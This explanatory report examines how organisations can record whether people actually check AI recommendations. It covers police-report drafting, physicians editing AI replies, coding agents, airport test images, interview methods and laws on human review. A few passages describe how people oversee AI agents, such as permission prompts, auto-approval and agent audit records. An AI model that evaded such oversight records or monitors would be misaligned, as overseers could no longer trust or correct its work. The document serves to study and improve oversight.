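Suppose a 300-word draft letter tells a claimant "You earned more than the limit in March", and the caseworker changes "more" to "less". The edit reverses the finding but changes only 0.3% of the text. Another caseworker might rewrite the greeting and closing paragraph, changing 20% of the letter without checking any figures.

The content of an edit is therefore better evidence than its size. Changing "more" to "less" suggests that the caseworker noticed something about the income. An unedited letter, like an accepted recommendation, may or may not have been checked.

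Unused drafts are ambiguous too. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from audit logs that 75 health professionals in New York City used 19.4% of AI drafts. But the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so even a good draft could go unused because the message needed no reply.

### Police reports written with Draft One

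Axon's Draft One uses a language model to write a police report from an officer's body-camera audio. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and submits it or copies it into the department's own system.

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One kept neither the original draft nor any later version. An Axon product manager had said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. The audit log showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not whether the officer or the software had written a false sentence in the report. Replying to criticism of the product, Axon said its tools have "specific controls that keep officers in-the-loop".

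California then passed a law requiring police to keep these drafts. The governor signed it on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Under *Penal Code section 13663*, which was still in force in late August 2026, a police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report. The agency must also record who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign it to confirm that they reviewed it and that the facts are correct. When the law passed, EFF noted that police would have to get Axon to change Draft One, save the drafts themselves, or stop using the tool.

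Axon did change it, and its *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a setting that keeps the original draft. The setting is off by default, which Axon says gives agencies time to update their policies. A Californian agency therefore has to turn it on or preserve the drafts another way.

| What an auditor might ask | Draft retention off | Draft retention on |
|---|---|---|
| Did the officer use Draft One? | The log shows it | The log shows it |
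| What did the AI system write? | No record | The original draft |
| What did the officer type or dictate beforehand? | Only whether they added anything | Only whether they added anything |
| What changed before submission? | No record | A comparison of the draft and the final report shows it |
| In what order did the officer make the changes? | No record | No record |

The missing notes matter because Draft One works them into its narrative. If an officer types that a man reached for his waistband, the original draft may include that detail, and Axon will label the whole draft as AI-generated. An auditor who relied on that label could mistake the officer's account for something the AI had inferred from the recording.

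By default, Draft One doesn't write reports on felonies or arrests. For each request, the log stores the incident type, the charge level and whether there was an arrest, so a supervisor can see if an officer was refused a draft and then changed these details to get one.

Agencies can also make officers change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words before submitting a report. Moved words count as changed, so an officer could meet the requirement by reordering a few sentences. An officer with an accurate draft would have to make needless changes. Under such a rule, the amount of editing mostly shows that officers are complying with it.

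Axon has tried analysing the content of edits instead. Its *Detailed Explanation of Use Case* (2025) describes a language model that compares drafts with submitted reports and summarises what officers added, such as physical evidence, witness statements or charges. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes another project, which uses pairs of drafts and reports to learn each agency's preferred style. It keeps only patterns that appear in more than 60% of an agency's pairs. This threshold is sensible for learning style, but an auditor looking for signs of careful checking would need the rare edits it discards, such as the correction of a misheard name.

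### Errors planted in replies to patients

Researchers can test whether people who edit AI drafts also check them by putting known errors into the drafts. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician handled 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the replies contained errors.

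Epocrates reports that physicians sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

If these ranges apply to each of the four faulty drafts, seven to nine physicians sent each one untouched, and another four to eight edited it but left the error in. A hospital that treated any edit as proof of review would have counted the physicians who made those edits as careful. It would also have suspected physicians who sent the 14 sound drafts unedited, even though those drafts may have needed no changes.

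The physicians had no real patients to worry about, so they may have been less careful than usual. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained a planted error. If errors are rarer in practice, physicians may be less alert to them.

### Programmers and coding agents

In software work, the time before a click can be a poor measure of checking. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues showed this in *Reading Between the Lines* (2024), a study of an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as a programmer typed. The tool's log recorded when a suggestion appeared and whether the programmer accepted it. To find out what happened in between, the researchers had 21 programmers complete coding tasks, then watch recordings of their sessions and label what they had been doing, a form of cued recall.

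Checking suggestions took up about 22% of the programmers' time, more than any other activity. But they sometimes accepted a suggestion intending to check it later, so an acceptance within a second doesn't necessarily show that they trusted the code. A caseworker can't postpone the check if her click sends the decision to the claimant.

Programmers now often use agents that write, run and correct code over many steps. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask permission before certain actions. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. Users can also let the agent proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users did so in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%.

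Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may not be overseeing it less. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. They may also give the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions however closely they watched. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment. A long stretch without one, like an unedited letter, doesn't show whether the user was checking the work.

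### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have a well-established way of testing attention during ordinary work. Security officers who screen baggage almost never see a real bomb, so their record of real cases says little about whether they would spot one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the officer reports it and gives feedback. The main result is the hit rate:

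hit rate = planted threats detected ÷ planted threats shown

At one European airport, officers screening bags detected 88% of the planted threats. At many airports, European Union rules require officers whose detection rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

A high hit rate means little if the false threats are easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers from that airport to rate 600 of the test images. The officers considered 34% unrealistic, because the object seemed to pass through something else in the bag, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with the object among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the object inside a bag.

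Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how often officers would detect real threats. Unrealistic images could inflate it by roughly six percentage points. If officers detected all of the 34% of images that looked unrealistic, they needed to detect only 54 of the remaining 66 in every hundred to reach 88% overall, which is a hit rate of about 82% on realistic images. The rate could be lower still for real bombs, which may be better hidden than any test image.

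The rate is more dependable for comparing officers. Officers who detect more planted threats also do better in a separate certification test. But an officer who stopped every bag would have a perfect hit rate. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* therefore sets out four outcomes, depending on whether a threat is present and whether the officer reports one. An airport needs to know how often officers stop harmless bags as well as how often they catch planted threats.

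Draft One has a cruder version of the same idea. Agencies can have it add absurd sentences to a draft, such as one about a spy network of squirrels, which the officer must remove before submitting the report. An officer could find such a sentence by skimming. Real errors are sometimes just as obvious. Techdirt describes an AI-written report in Utah in which an officer turned into a frog, because a Disney film was playing in the background. But the Lafayette officers also found wrong names and number plates, which someone skimming for absurd sentences could easily miss.

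### Test cases in the benefits office

The benefits office could add 20 fictional claims a month, each with a wrong recommendation. The results would quickly distinguish the two offices that both reject 60 of 1,000 recommendations. The careful caseworkers, who catch three-quarters of the system's errors, should reject about 15 of the 20, while the inattentive ones, who reject 6% of recommendations at random, should reject about one.

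The office could make this comparison without knowing the right answer to any real claim. If caseworkers reject planted errors no more often than ordinary recommendations, their review is not detecting that kind of error.

The choice of errors would largely determine the test's result. An obvious error, such as an extra zero on a payslip, would make caseworkers look vigilant. A weekly wage that the system had read as monthly would be a harder and more useful test. Errors found in past appeals, with the names and figures changed, would be realistic but would omit mistakes that nobody had discovered.

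If each test claim takes five minutes, 20 of them add 100 minutes of casework a month, plus the time to write them. Fictional claims avoid the risk of a missed error harming a real claimant, but the software must still stop them before they lead to a letter or payment. Reactivity is likely here too. Caseworkers who know about the tests may check real claims more carefully, then become less careful if the tests stop.

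Twenty cases are enough to tell the two offices apart, but not to judge one person. If a caseworker caught 15 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate would run from about 53% to 89%. In a team of ten, each caseworker would see only two planted claims a month, so it would take ten months for her to see 20. Rankings based on monthly results would mostly reflect luck, and would give staff a reason to look for the planted claims and warn one another.

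## How can reasons be collected from a sample of decisions?

Planted errors can show that a caseworker missed a misread wage, but not whether she skipped the payslip or read it and trusted the system's figure. To find out, the office has to ask her. Three short questions might take two minutes per recommendation, so asking about all 1,000 monthly recommendations would take more than 33 hours, while asking about 100 would take a little over three. Asking about only a few claims also leaves time for slower methods, such as having the caseworker watch a replay of her screen.

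### Short notes and random prompts

The easiest method is for the caseworker to write a two-line note when she decides. She writes what she looked at on one line ("Two newest payslips, both after her hours were cut") and what settled the claim on the other ("Still over the limit"). She has little to remember because the claim is still in front of her. Writing the note before she presses Accept can change her decision, as the justification alert did in the antibiotic trial. She can avoid this by writing it just after the software has stored the decision.

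Randomly timed prompts come from psychologists' research on daily life, where the method is called experience sampling. Software interrupts people at unpredictable times and asks what they are doing and thinking. The answers give a good estimate of how people spend their time but a poor estimate of how many decisions they check, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long task than in a short one.

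Suppose a caseworker approves 90 claims in six seconds each and spends ten minutes on each of ten others. The quick approvals make up 90% of her decisions but take only nine of her 109 minutes, so about 92% of prompts sent at random moments would arrive during the slow claims. An office worried that staff approve claims without reading them should therefore sample random decisions rather than random moments.

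### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, people practise thinking aloud on simple puzzles, then say whatever passes through their minds as they work. The researcher says little except to remind them to keep talking. The sepsis studies used this method to find out which parts of a recommendation clinicians adopted.

In *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes*, Whitehead, Taylor and Polman (2015) tested thinking aloud on 60 golfers, half of them novices. Some voiced their thoughts before and after each putt, some also explained those thoughts, and the rest putted in silence. Those who explained their thoughts spoke 385 words on average, compared with 141 for those who only voiced them, and neither group putted worse than the silent one. Putting is very different from assessing a claim, but the result fits the earlier finding that thinking aloud without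 explaining the thoughts does not change performance on mental tasks.

The recording will still be incomplete. *Why the gaze behavior of expert physicians and novice medical students differ* points out that people think faster than they speak, so they report only some of their thoughts. They may also say what sounds respectable when a researcher is listening, a risk that *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* acknowledges in its own study of physicians. Recording in a shared benefits office is also a practical problem, because caseworkers would be reading claimants' details out loud.

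### Cued recall with a screen replay

With cued recall, the software records the caseworker's screen while she works undisturbed. As soon as she has finished, she watches the recording, pausing at each event to say what she was thinking at that point.

In the Copilot study by Mozannar and colleagues, explaining about 12 minutes of coding, on average, took an hour of each programmer's time. The researchers limited coding to 20 minutes so that programmers would still remember what they had done. The replay began within minutes, and each programmer labelled about 150 stretches between logged events.

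The labels were informative. Programmers later edited 18% of the accepted suggestions they said they had checked first, and 53% of those they said they had accepted intending to check later. But programmers chose the labels after finishing the task, when they already knew which suggestions they had edited, which may have influenced their choice.

Hindsight also affected some of the doctors in *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency*. In interviews after seeing patients, they judged their decisions instead of recalling them, with remarks such as "I should have done this". *EYE-ECG*, a trial that used replays of experts' eye movements to teach students to read heart recordings, suggests that reports given after a task are most accurate when the task lasts five to ten seconds.

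Discussing a video of a decision, even straight afterwards, can reveal different reasoning from thinking aloud. Abdulmohdi (2026), in *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*, recorded 23 final-year students who thought aloud for 15 minutes while caring for a manikin with worsening symptoms. They discussed the video immediately after the session. Abdulmohdi searched both sets of transcripts for 12 kinds of biased reasoning. While the students worked, the most common was gathering information in an order that made them miss something. In the discussion, they more often judged the patient by resemblance to a typical case. One researcher did most of the coding, so some of the difference could come from how that person interpreted the transcripts.

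Longer delays add to the problem. In their second study, Whitehead and colleagues recorded experienced golfers explaining their thoughts over six holes, then interviewed them ten minutes, one day and two days later. The interviews and recordings agreed on only 38 to 41% of the factors that golfers said had influenced their decisions. Six holes can take more than an hour, so even the first interview came well after some of the decisions. The mismatch doesn't show which account was right, because golfers could have remembered things in the interviews that they never said on the course.

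A replay can be a timeline instead of a film. *RECAP* (2026) describes a tool for programming courses that merges a student's conversation with an AI assistant and the saved versions of the code into one timeline, so a teacher can see which suggestions the student kept and which they rewrote. The benefits office could build a similar timeline from its logs, though it would contain only the events the software had recorded.

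### Critical-decision interviews

Some claims deserve a longer conversation. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* describes an interview technique that he and two colleagues developed in 1988 while working with fire commanders. The interviewer asks an expert about one real event that was out of the ordinary. Islam, Weir and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases*, used it with ten specialists. In the benefits office, its four phases might look like this:

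1. The caseworker picks a recent claim that she found difficult and tells its story from beginning to end.
2. She and the interviewer put the events in order and mark each point where she had to decide something.
3. The interviewer returns to each of these points and asks what she noticed, what she was trying to achieve and whether she had a gut feeling.
4. The interviewer changes the facts, for instance by asking what she would have done if the payslips had been weekly.

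These interviews can bring out reasons that no menu would list. One specialist told Islam and colleagues that some doctors keep patients on antibiotics longer than usual because they are anxious about stopping. The specialist said these doctors never explain why they are anxious, either in the medical record or to themselves.

The method is slow. *Decision-centered design of a clinical decision support system* reports spending two hours with each clinician. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, recommend these methods for complex and uncertain work by experts, which rules out most routine refusals. Because caseworkers would choose memorable claims, the interviews also couldn't show how often anyone skips the payslips. They would be more useful for finding out what to ask on a shorter form.

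### Interviews run by an AI

A language model can hold many interviews at once, which removes much of the cost. Anthropic (2025) used its model Claude to interview 1,250 professionals about how they work with AI. Claude drafted a plan, which researchers edited, and then held a written conversation of 10 to 15 minutes with each person, adapting its questions to the answers. Researchers analysed the transcripts with Claude's help. In a later study, Anthropic used the same tool to interview 80,508 people in 159 countries.

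Anthropic compared what the professionals said with its records of how people use Claude.

| | Working with the AI on a task | Handing the task to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals describing AI's main role | 65% | 35% |
| Tasks in Claude conversations | 47% | 49% |

People may have overstated their own part in the work, but Anthropic offers several other explanations. The interviewees came from crowdwork platforms and may differ from Claude's usual users. They may also use other AI systems for other tasks, or rework Claude's output after the conversation ends. In addition, one row counts people and the other counts tasks. If every user worked with the AI on 55% of tasks and handed over the other 45%, they could all truthfully say they mainly worked with it.

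A better test would ask people about their own recent sessions. Anthropic (2026) came closer to this by linking about 9,700 people's survey answers to a sample of their Claude sessions, but the survey asked what share of their work AI could do on its own, not how they had worked in those sessions. The benefits office could do better by asking about a single claim and comparing the answer with that claim's log.

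*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human interviewers by randomly assigning 41 students to a text interview with either a small language model or a trained but non-expert person. The median interview lasted about 28 or 29 minutes in both groups. The model asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the human interviewers, and its interviews produced 65% more text. Coders found no clear difference in how specific the answers were, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for the human interviewers.

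Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions. Five of the 20 did so, 22 times in all. They may have felt less obliged to answer a machine, or grown tired of its follow-up questions. The model also malfunctioned on the first day, repeating questions and once producing long irrelevant passages, so the researchers discarded the four interviews it conducted that day. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), which reports on voice interviews, describes the richness of the answers and the accuracy of the transcripts as untested.

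### The six methods compared

The times for notes and prompts in this table are estimates. The others are based on the studies above.

| Method | Delay | Burden | Accuracy | Reactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-line note | None, or seconds | About a minute | Little to forget, but easy to fill with a stock phrase | Can change the decision if written before it is final |
| Randomly timed prompt | None | About a minute, plus the interruption | Captures the current thought, but misses most quick decisions | Interrupts the claim in progress |
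| Thinking aloud | None | As long as the task, plus practice | Captures passing thoughts, but only those people have time to say | Little if people only voice thoughts, more if they explain them |
| Cued recall | Minutes | About an hour for 12 minutes of work | Detailed, but open to hindsight | Cannot change the replayed decision |
| Critical-decision interview | Often days or longer | Up to two hours | Rich on hard cases, but open to reconstruction | Cannot change the decision discussed |
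| AI-run interview | Any | 10 to 30 minutes | Depends on the delay, and people may skip questions | Cannot change a decision already made |

Any of these methods can affect the decisions that people make afterwards.

### A record for the benefits office

The office wants to know how caseworkers handle ordinary claims, so it needs short answers about many claims chosen at random. It could collect them as follows:

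1. The caseworker presses Accept or Reject, and the software locks her decision.
2. The software selects one claim in ten at random, using the same rate for accepted and rejected recommendations.
3. If it selects her claim, three questions appear at once, with the claim still on screen.
4. The software stores her answers with the log entry, and managers agree not to use them to assess her performance.
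5. A colleague checks every selected claim before the decision goes out.

The questions are "What did you check before you decided?", "What did the recommendation add?" and "What would have changed your decision?"

She answers the first question in her own words, because an unprompted detail is better evidence than a ticked box. A button beside the text box is marked "I did not check". The other two questions follow even if she presses it, so she can't use it to finish the form quickly.

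Answers to the second question can distinguish caseworkers whose log entries look the same. One might answer "Nothing, I already had the same figure", and another "I took the income from it". The third question is about something that never happened, so the answer is weak evidence of how the caseworker decided. It can still help the claimant if it names a document the claimant could send.

The colleague checks the selected claims because the office can't knowingly send out a refusal that nobody has examined. If the colleague checked only the claims marked "I did not check", admitting it would create extra work and draw attention to the caseworker. Checking every selected claim means that caseworkers get the same check whatever they answer. At ten minutes each, checking 100 claims would take about 17 hours a month, far longer than collecting the answers, but the office would also learn which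 decisions were right.

Deciding how specific an answer should be is similar to a problem that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, addressed in comments on draft rules for automated decisions in Colorado. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, which summarises those comments, she argues that telling a job applicant that an employer considered "employment information" gives the applicant nothing to investigate. The applicant can check a more specific reason, such as having four recorded months of experience when the job requires twelve. Thornhill also separates the factors behind a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it, as the first two questions on the form do.

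Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a fuller record for AI agents, covering what the agent claimed, the evidence, the tests, what was missing and the verdict. Under their rule, an agent could not make a lasting change without such a record. Software can fill in all these fields for every step, but a busy caseworker doesn't have time to.

For claim 4471, three caseworkers who accepted the refusal might complete the form like this:

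| Question | Good record | Honest record of an unchecked claim | Poor record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did you check? | All three payslips. The oldest is from before her hours were cut, so I used the other two. | I did not check. | Documents checked. |
| What did the recommendation add? | Nothing. I had already worked out that she was €40 over the limit. | Everything. I took the income from it. | It was helpful. |
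| What would have changed your decision? | A payslip for a full month on her new hours. | A warning that one payslip was out of date. | Different circumstances. |

A colleague could open the payslips and confirm the dates and the €40. The poor record may be true, but it would fit almost any claim, so nobody could show it was wrong. The honest record is much more useful to the office, because it identifies a refusal that needs checking and a warning the software could display.

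### How many claims to ask about

At one claim in ten, the office would collect about 94 records of acceptances a month and reach 400 in a little over four months. Suppose that in 100 of the 400 (25%), the caseworker says she did not check. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.042

The margin is about 4 percentage points, so the share for all acceptances probably lies between 21% and 29%. With 940 acceptances a month, that is roughly 195 to 275 claims. Halving the margin would require four times as many records.

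Rejections are much rarer, so the office would collect only about 26 records of them over the same period, with a margin of up to 19 points. It could collect more by asking about every rejection and only a tenth of acceptances, but that would discourage overrides almost as much as a reason field that opens only on Reject. In the earlier example, the caseworker would override only if she thought the recommendation was at least 59% likely to be wrong, compared with 60% with that reason field. The office would do better to wait a year, when it would have about 72 rejection records and a margin of about 12 points.

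The margin of error accounts only for chance in which claims the software selected, not for caseworkers who say they checked when they didn't. If only half of those who skipped the check admitted it, a reported skip rate of 25% would mean a true rate of 50%. Comparing answers with the log can reveal some false ones, such as a description of payslips the caseworker never opened, but it can't reveal that a caseworker opened the payslips without reading them.

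### The effect on later decisions

Because the questions appear only after the software has locked the decision, they can affect only later decisions. A caseworker who has just had to say what she checked may open the payslips on her next claim so that she'll have something to write. Double and Birney cite studies that used this effect deliberately, in which measuring people's behaviour helped to reduce smoking and increase exercise. More checking would be welcome in the benefits office, but the records would then show more careful work than caseworkers did before the questions began.

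To measure this effect, the office needs a randomly chosen comparison group of caseworkers who never receive the questions. It can then compare the two groups' override rates across all their claims. Unselected claims from the other caseworkers can't serve as the comparison, because expecting questions may affect how they decide those claims too.

Suppose the questions raise the override rate from 6% to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

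(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.09 × 0.91) ÷ (0.09 − 0.06)² ≈ 1,200 claims

With half of the 1,000 monthly recommendations in each group, that would take two to three months. To collect as many records as before during that time, the software would have to select one in five claims from the caseworkers who receive questions.

The formula treats every claim as independent, but decisions by the same caseworker tend to be alike. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per caseworker and ρ is the correlation between those decisions. With 200 claims each and a correlation of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 3. Each group would then need about 3,600 claims from 18 caseworkers, so a small office would have to join with others. Alternatively, each caseworker could have some months with questions and some without, in random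 order, but habits from the months with questions might carry over and hide part of the effect.

### Which parts have been tested

The best-supported part of the design is asking people soon after they act, with the case in front of them. The programmers in the Copilot study labelled their actions this way, and their labels matched what they later did with the code. They also admitted incomplete checking, labelling 61 stretches as accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it. But they were volunteers in a research project, and an unchecked line of code in a practice task harmed nobody. A caseworker may be less willing to make such an admission, because she would be telling her employer that she had refused someone's benefits without looking at the file.

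None of these studies tested whether a promise of no penalty makes such answers honest at work. The Copilot study offered an "IDK" ("I don't know") button, which accounted for about a tenth of all labels. Most of these came from two people, because their recordings were unclear, so the figure is weak evidence of how readily people admit to not checking.

The antibiotic trial can't show how asking three questions about a random tenth of completed claims would affect later claims, because its clinicians gave their reasons before completing the order. Statistical reasoning that applies in any workplace supports random selection and a comparison group, but the wording of the three questions is new and would need its own trial.

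The office could start with a pilot in which ten caseworkers each complete the form for a few claims and then watch a replay of the same claims. If a caseworker wrote that she had compared the payslips, but the replay showed only the first one on her screen, the office would know that the first question needed rewording or that the answers needed checking against the log.

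## What records of human judgement does the law require?

None of the laws described here would require the benefits office to ask its caseworkers those three questions. Some require a log of what the AI system did, and others apply only if no person took a real part in the decision, so the office needs evidence that someone did. Public bodies must often give the claimant a reason as well, but the law seldom requires a record of how the caseworker reached her decision.

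### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets some of its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but for most systems the Act doesn't specify which fields the logs must contain.

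The EU AI Act specifies what logs must contain for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. The log must cover at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Under Article 14, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The log must name both of them, but it doesn't have to record why they confirmed the match.

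Article 14 also requires, in general terms, that the person overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. The article does not require a record of whether she did any of this in a particular case.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. A caseworker accepted the refusal of claim 4471 on 12 March. If the office kept its logs for only six months, it could delete that entry on 12 September, perhaps days before the claimant's appeal reached a manager.

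Under Article 86, the claimant could ask the office to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The office might satisfy this by answering, "The system assessed your income, a caseworker reviewed the result, and your income is above the limit." It could write that answer from the log without asking the caseworker.

The logging, oversight and deployer duties were due to apply to such systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

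Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. Providers who follow a European standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act once the European Commission has cited that standard in the Official Journal. European standards bodies have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1). An international project, ISO/IEC 24970, covers event logging in AI systems and a common structure for the data. That structure could hold a caseworker's reason, but only if the office's software prompts her to enter one.

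### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR and UK law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the benefits office. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. To treat claim 4471 as a human decision, the office must be able to show that the caseworker considered the claim rather than just clicking through it.

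Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. The guidelines say organisations should record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it occurs, in their data protection impact assessment. That assessment describes the process for all claims, so it can't show whether anyone opened the payslips for a particular claim.

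In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. A company in Uber's position therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did, although neither the GDPR nor the court specified what form that evidence must take.

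A decision can also count as automated before it reaches the person who signs it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use when deciding on loans. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The rate at which people follow a system's output could therefore become legal evidence, even though it is ambiguous.

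In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. That right concerns the automated part of a decision, so it would not oblige a caseworker to explain their own reasoning.

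The UK replaced Article 22 with new provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. People subject to a significant automated decision can demand information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An office does not have to provide these safeguards if it can point to meaningful human involvement, which matters for tools such as the Home Office's IPIC. The Act does not list the evidence an office must keep.

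The same Act removed a duty on police forces to log a justification each time someone consulted or disclosed personal data in their systems. They must still log the date and time and, as far as possible, who was involved. Ministers argued that an officer who looked up a record improperly was unlikely to enter an honest justification. The removed duty concerned access to files and did not involve AI recommendations, but the argument also applies to a caseworker who types "documents checked" without having checked them.

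### Colorado's presumption

In Colorado, an employer that can't show what its reviewer did may have to assume that the AI output influenced the decision. The state's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. Developers and deployers must keep for at least three years the records needed to demonstrate compliance, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

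The act applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The attorney general's office had to turn this into a test, and its August draft offered two versions. Both presumed influence in certain circumstances and let the deployer rebut the presumption. According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, they differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut. In October the office chose the version that made rebuttal easier, and it adopted the rules on 19 November.

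*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text of Rule 6.2, which applies when an AI system ranks, scores or classifies a person, or makes a recommendation about them. The state presumes that the output influenced the hiring decision if it was "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". In the rule's example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the score "was seen by the decision maker during the decision".

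This manager can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review", but a manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot. The table lists the kinds of evidence Staney reports from the rule alongside records an employer might hold.

| Evidence the rule accepts | What an employer could produce | What that would leave open |
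|---|---|---|
| "An independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" | Interview notes, or a log of opened documents | Whether the manager relied on them |
| "The time reasonably necessary" for the review | Screen timings and caseload figures | Whether she spent the time reviewing |
| Authority to conduct her own review | A job description or written policy | Whether managers discourage disagreement |
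| Expertise in the subject | Qualifications and training records | Whether she applied it to this candidate |
| A decision "not consistent with the ADMT output" | A log of overrides | Whether the override was sound |

None of these items explains why the manager chose one candidate over another, though such an explanation could help to prove the review. Answer-first recording could give an employer stronger evidence. If the software locked the manager's judgement before showing the score, and logged which documents she had opened by then, the employer could show directly that she formed a view without the AI. Very short reviews would count against an employer, and an average of 1.2 seconds per case, as at Cigna, would be almost impossible to defend.

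Overrides of other candidates' scores are the least reliable kind of evidence. If they count, the inattentive benefits office could cite 60 a month, even though it rejects recommendations at random.

When an employer rebuts the presumption, the tool falls outside the act for that decision, so the act doesn't entitle the rejected candidate to an explanation of the tool's role or to a human review. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's act with California's rules, which apply only where a system substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool falls outside California's rules if a reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The relevant facts are similar in Colorado, but the act presumes that the score mattered.

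### Reasons after a rejection in Colorado

If the presumption stands, a rejected applicant must receive a disclosure within 30 days and can ask for a human review. The employer then has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to finish the review, and AI "may not assist" in the review.

The clearest demand for written reasoning appeared in the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). For each human review, the deployer would have had to keep:

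- the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training
- the times of the review
- the primary evidence available, including anything the applicant sent
- the reviewer's access to the tool's intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors
- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output
- a written justification for that decision

The applicant would also have received the reviewer's reasons, which had to be specific to the evidence and could not just repeat the tool's general logic. The department revised and renumbered the rules after August, so this list of what it first proposed may not match what deployers must keep now.

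Even this list would have covered only the second decision. The person who made the original decision would not have had to record a justification. The draft's sample disclosures show that the applicant might learn little about that person. In one, an organisation refuses a grant for home-buying costs because the applicant's income is above the limit, and tells him that an employee reviewed the decision. He could not tell from the letter whether the employee had worked through his bank statements or just clicked Accept.

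The August draft also treated a full reversal as a sign that a review had been meaningful. But a reviewer can reverse a decision carelessly, or spend an hour on a sound refusal before confirming it.

### Objections to the Colorado rules

Business groups wanted the law to give more weight to a person's formal power to decide. *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, asked the state to presume that the act does not cover general-purpose AI tools when a human keeps full decision authority. That approach would count all four caseworkers who accepted the refusal of claim 4471 as exercising human judgement, even though one of them never read the file.

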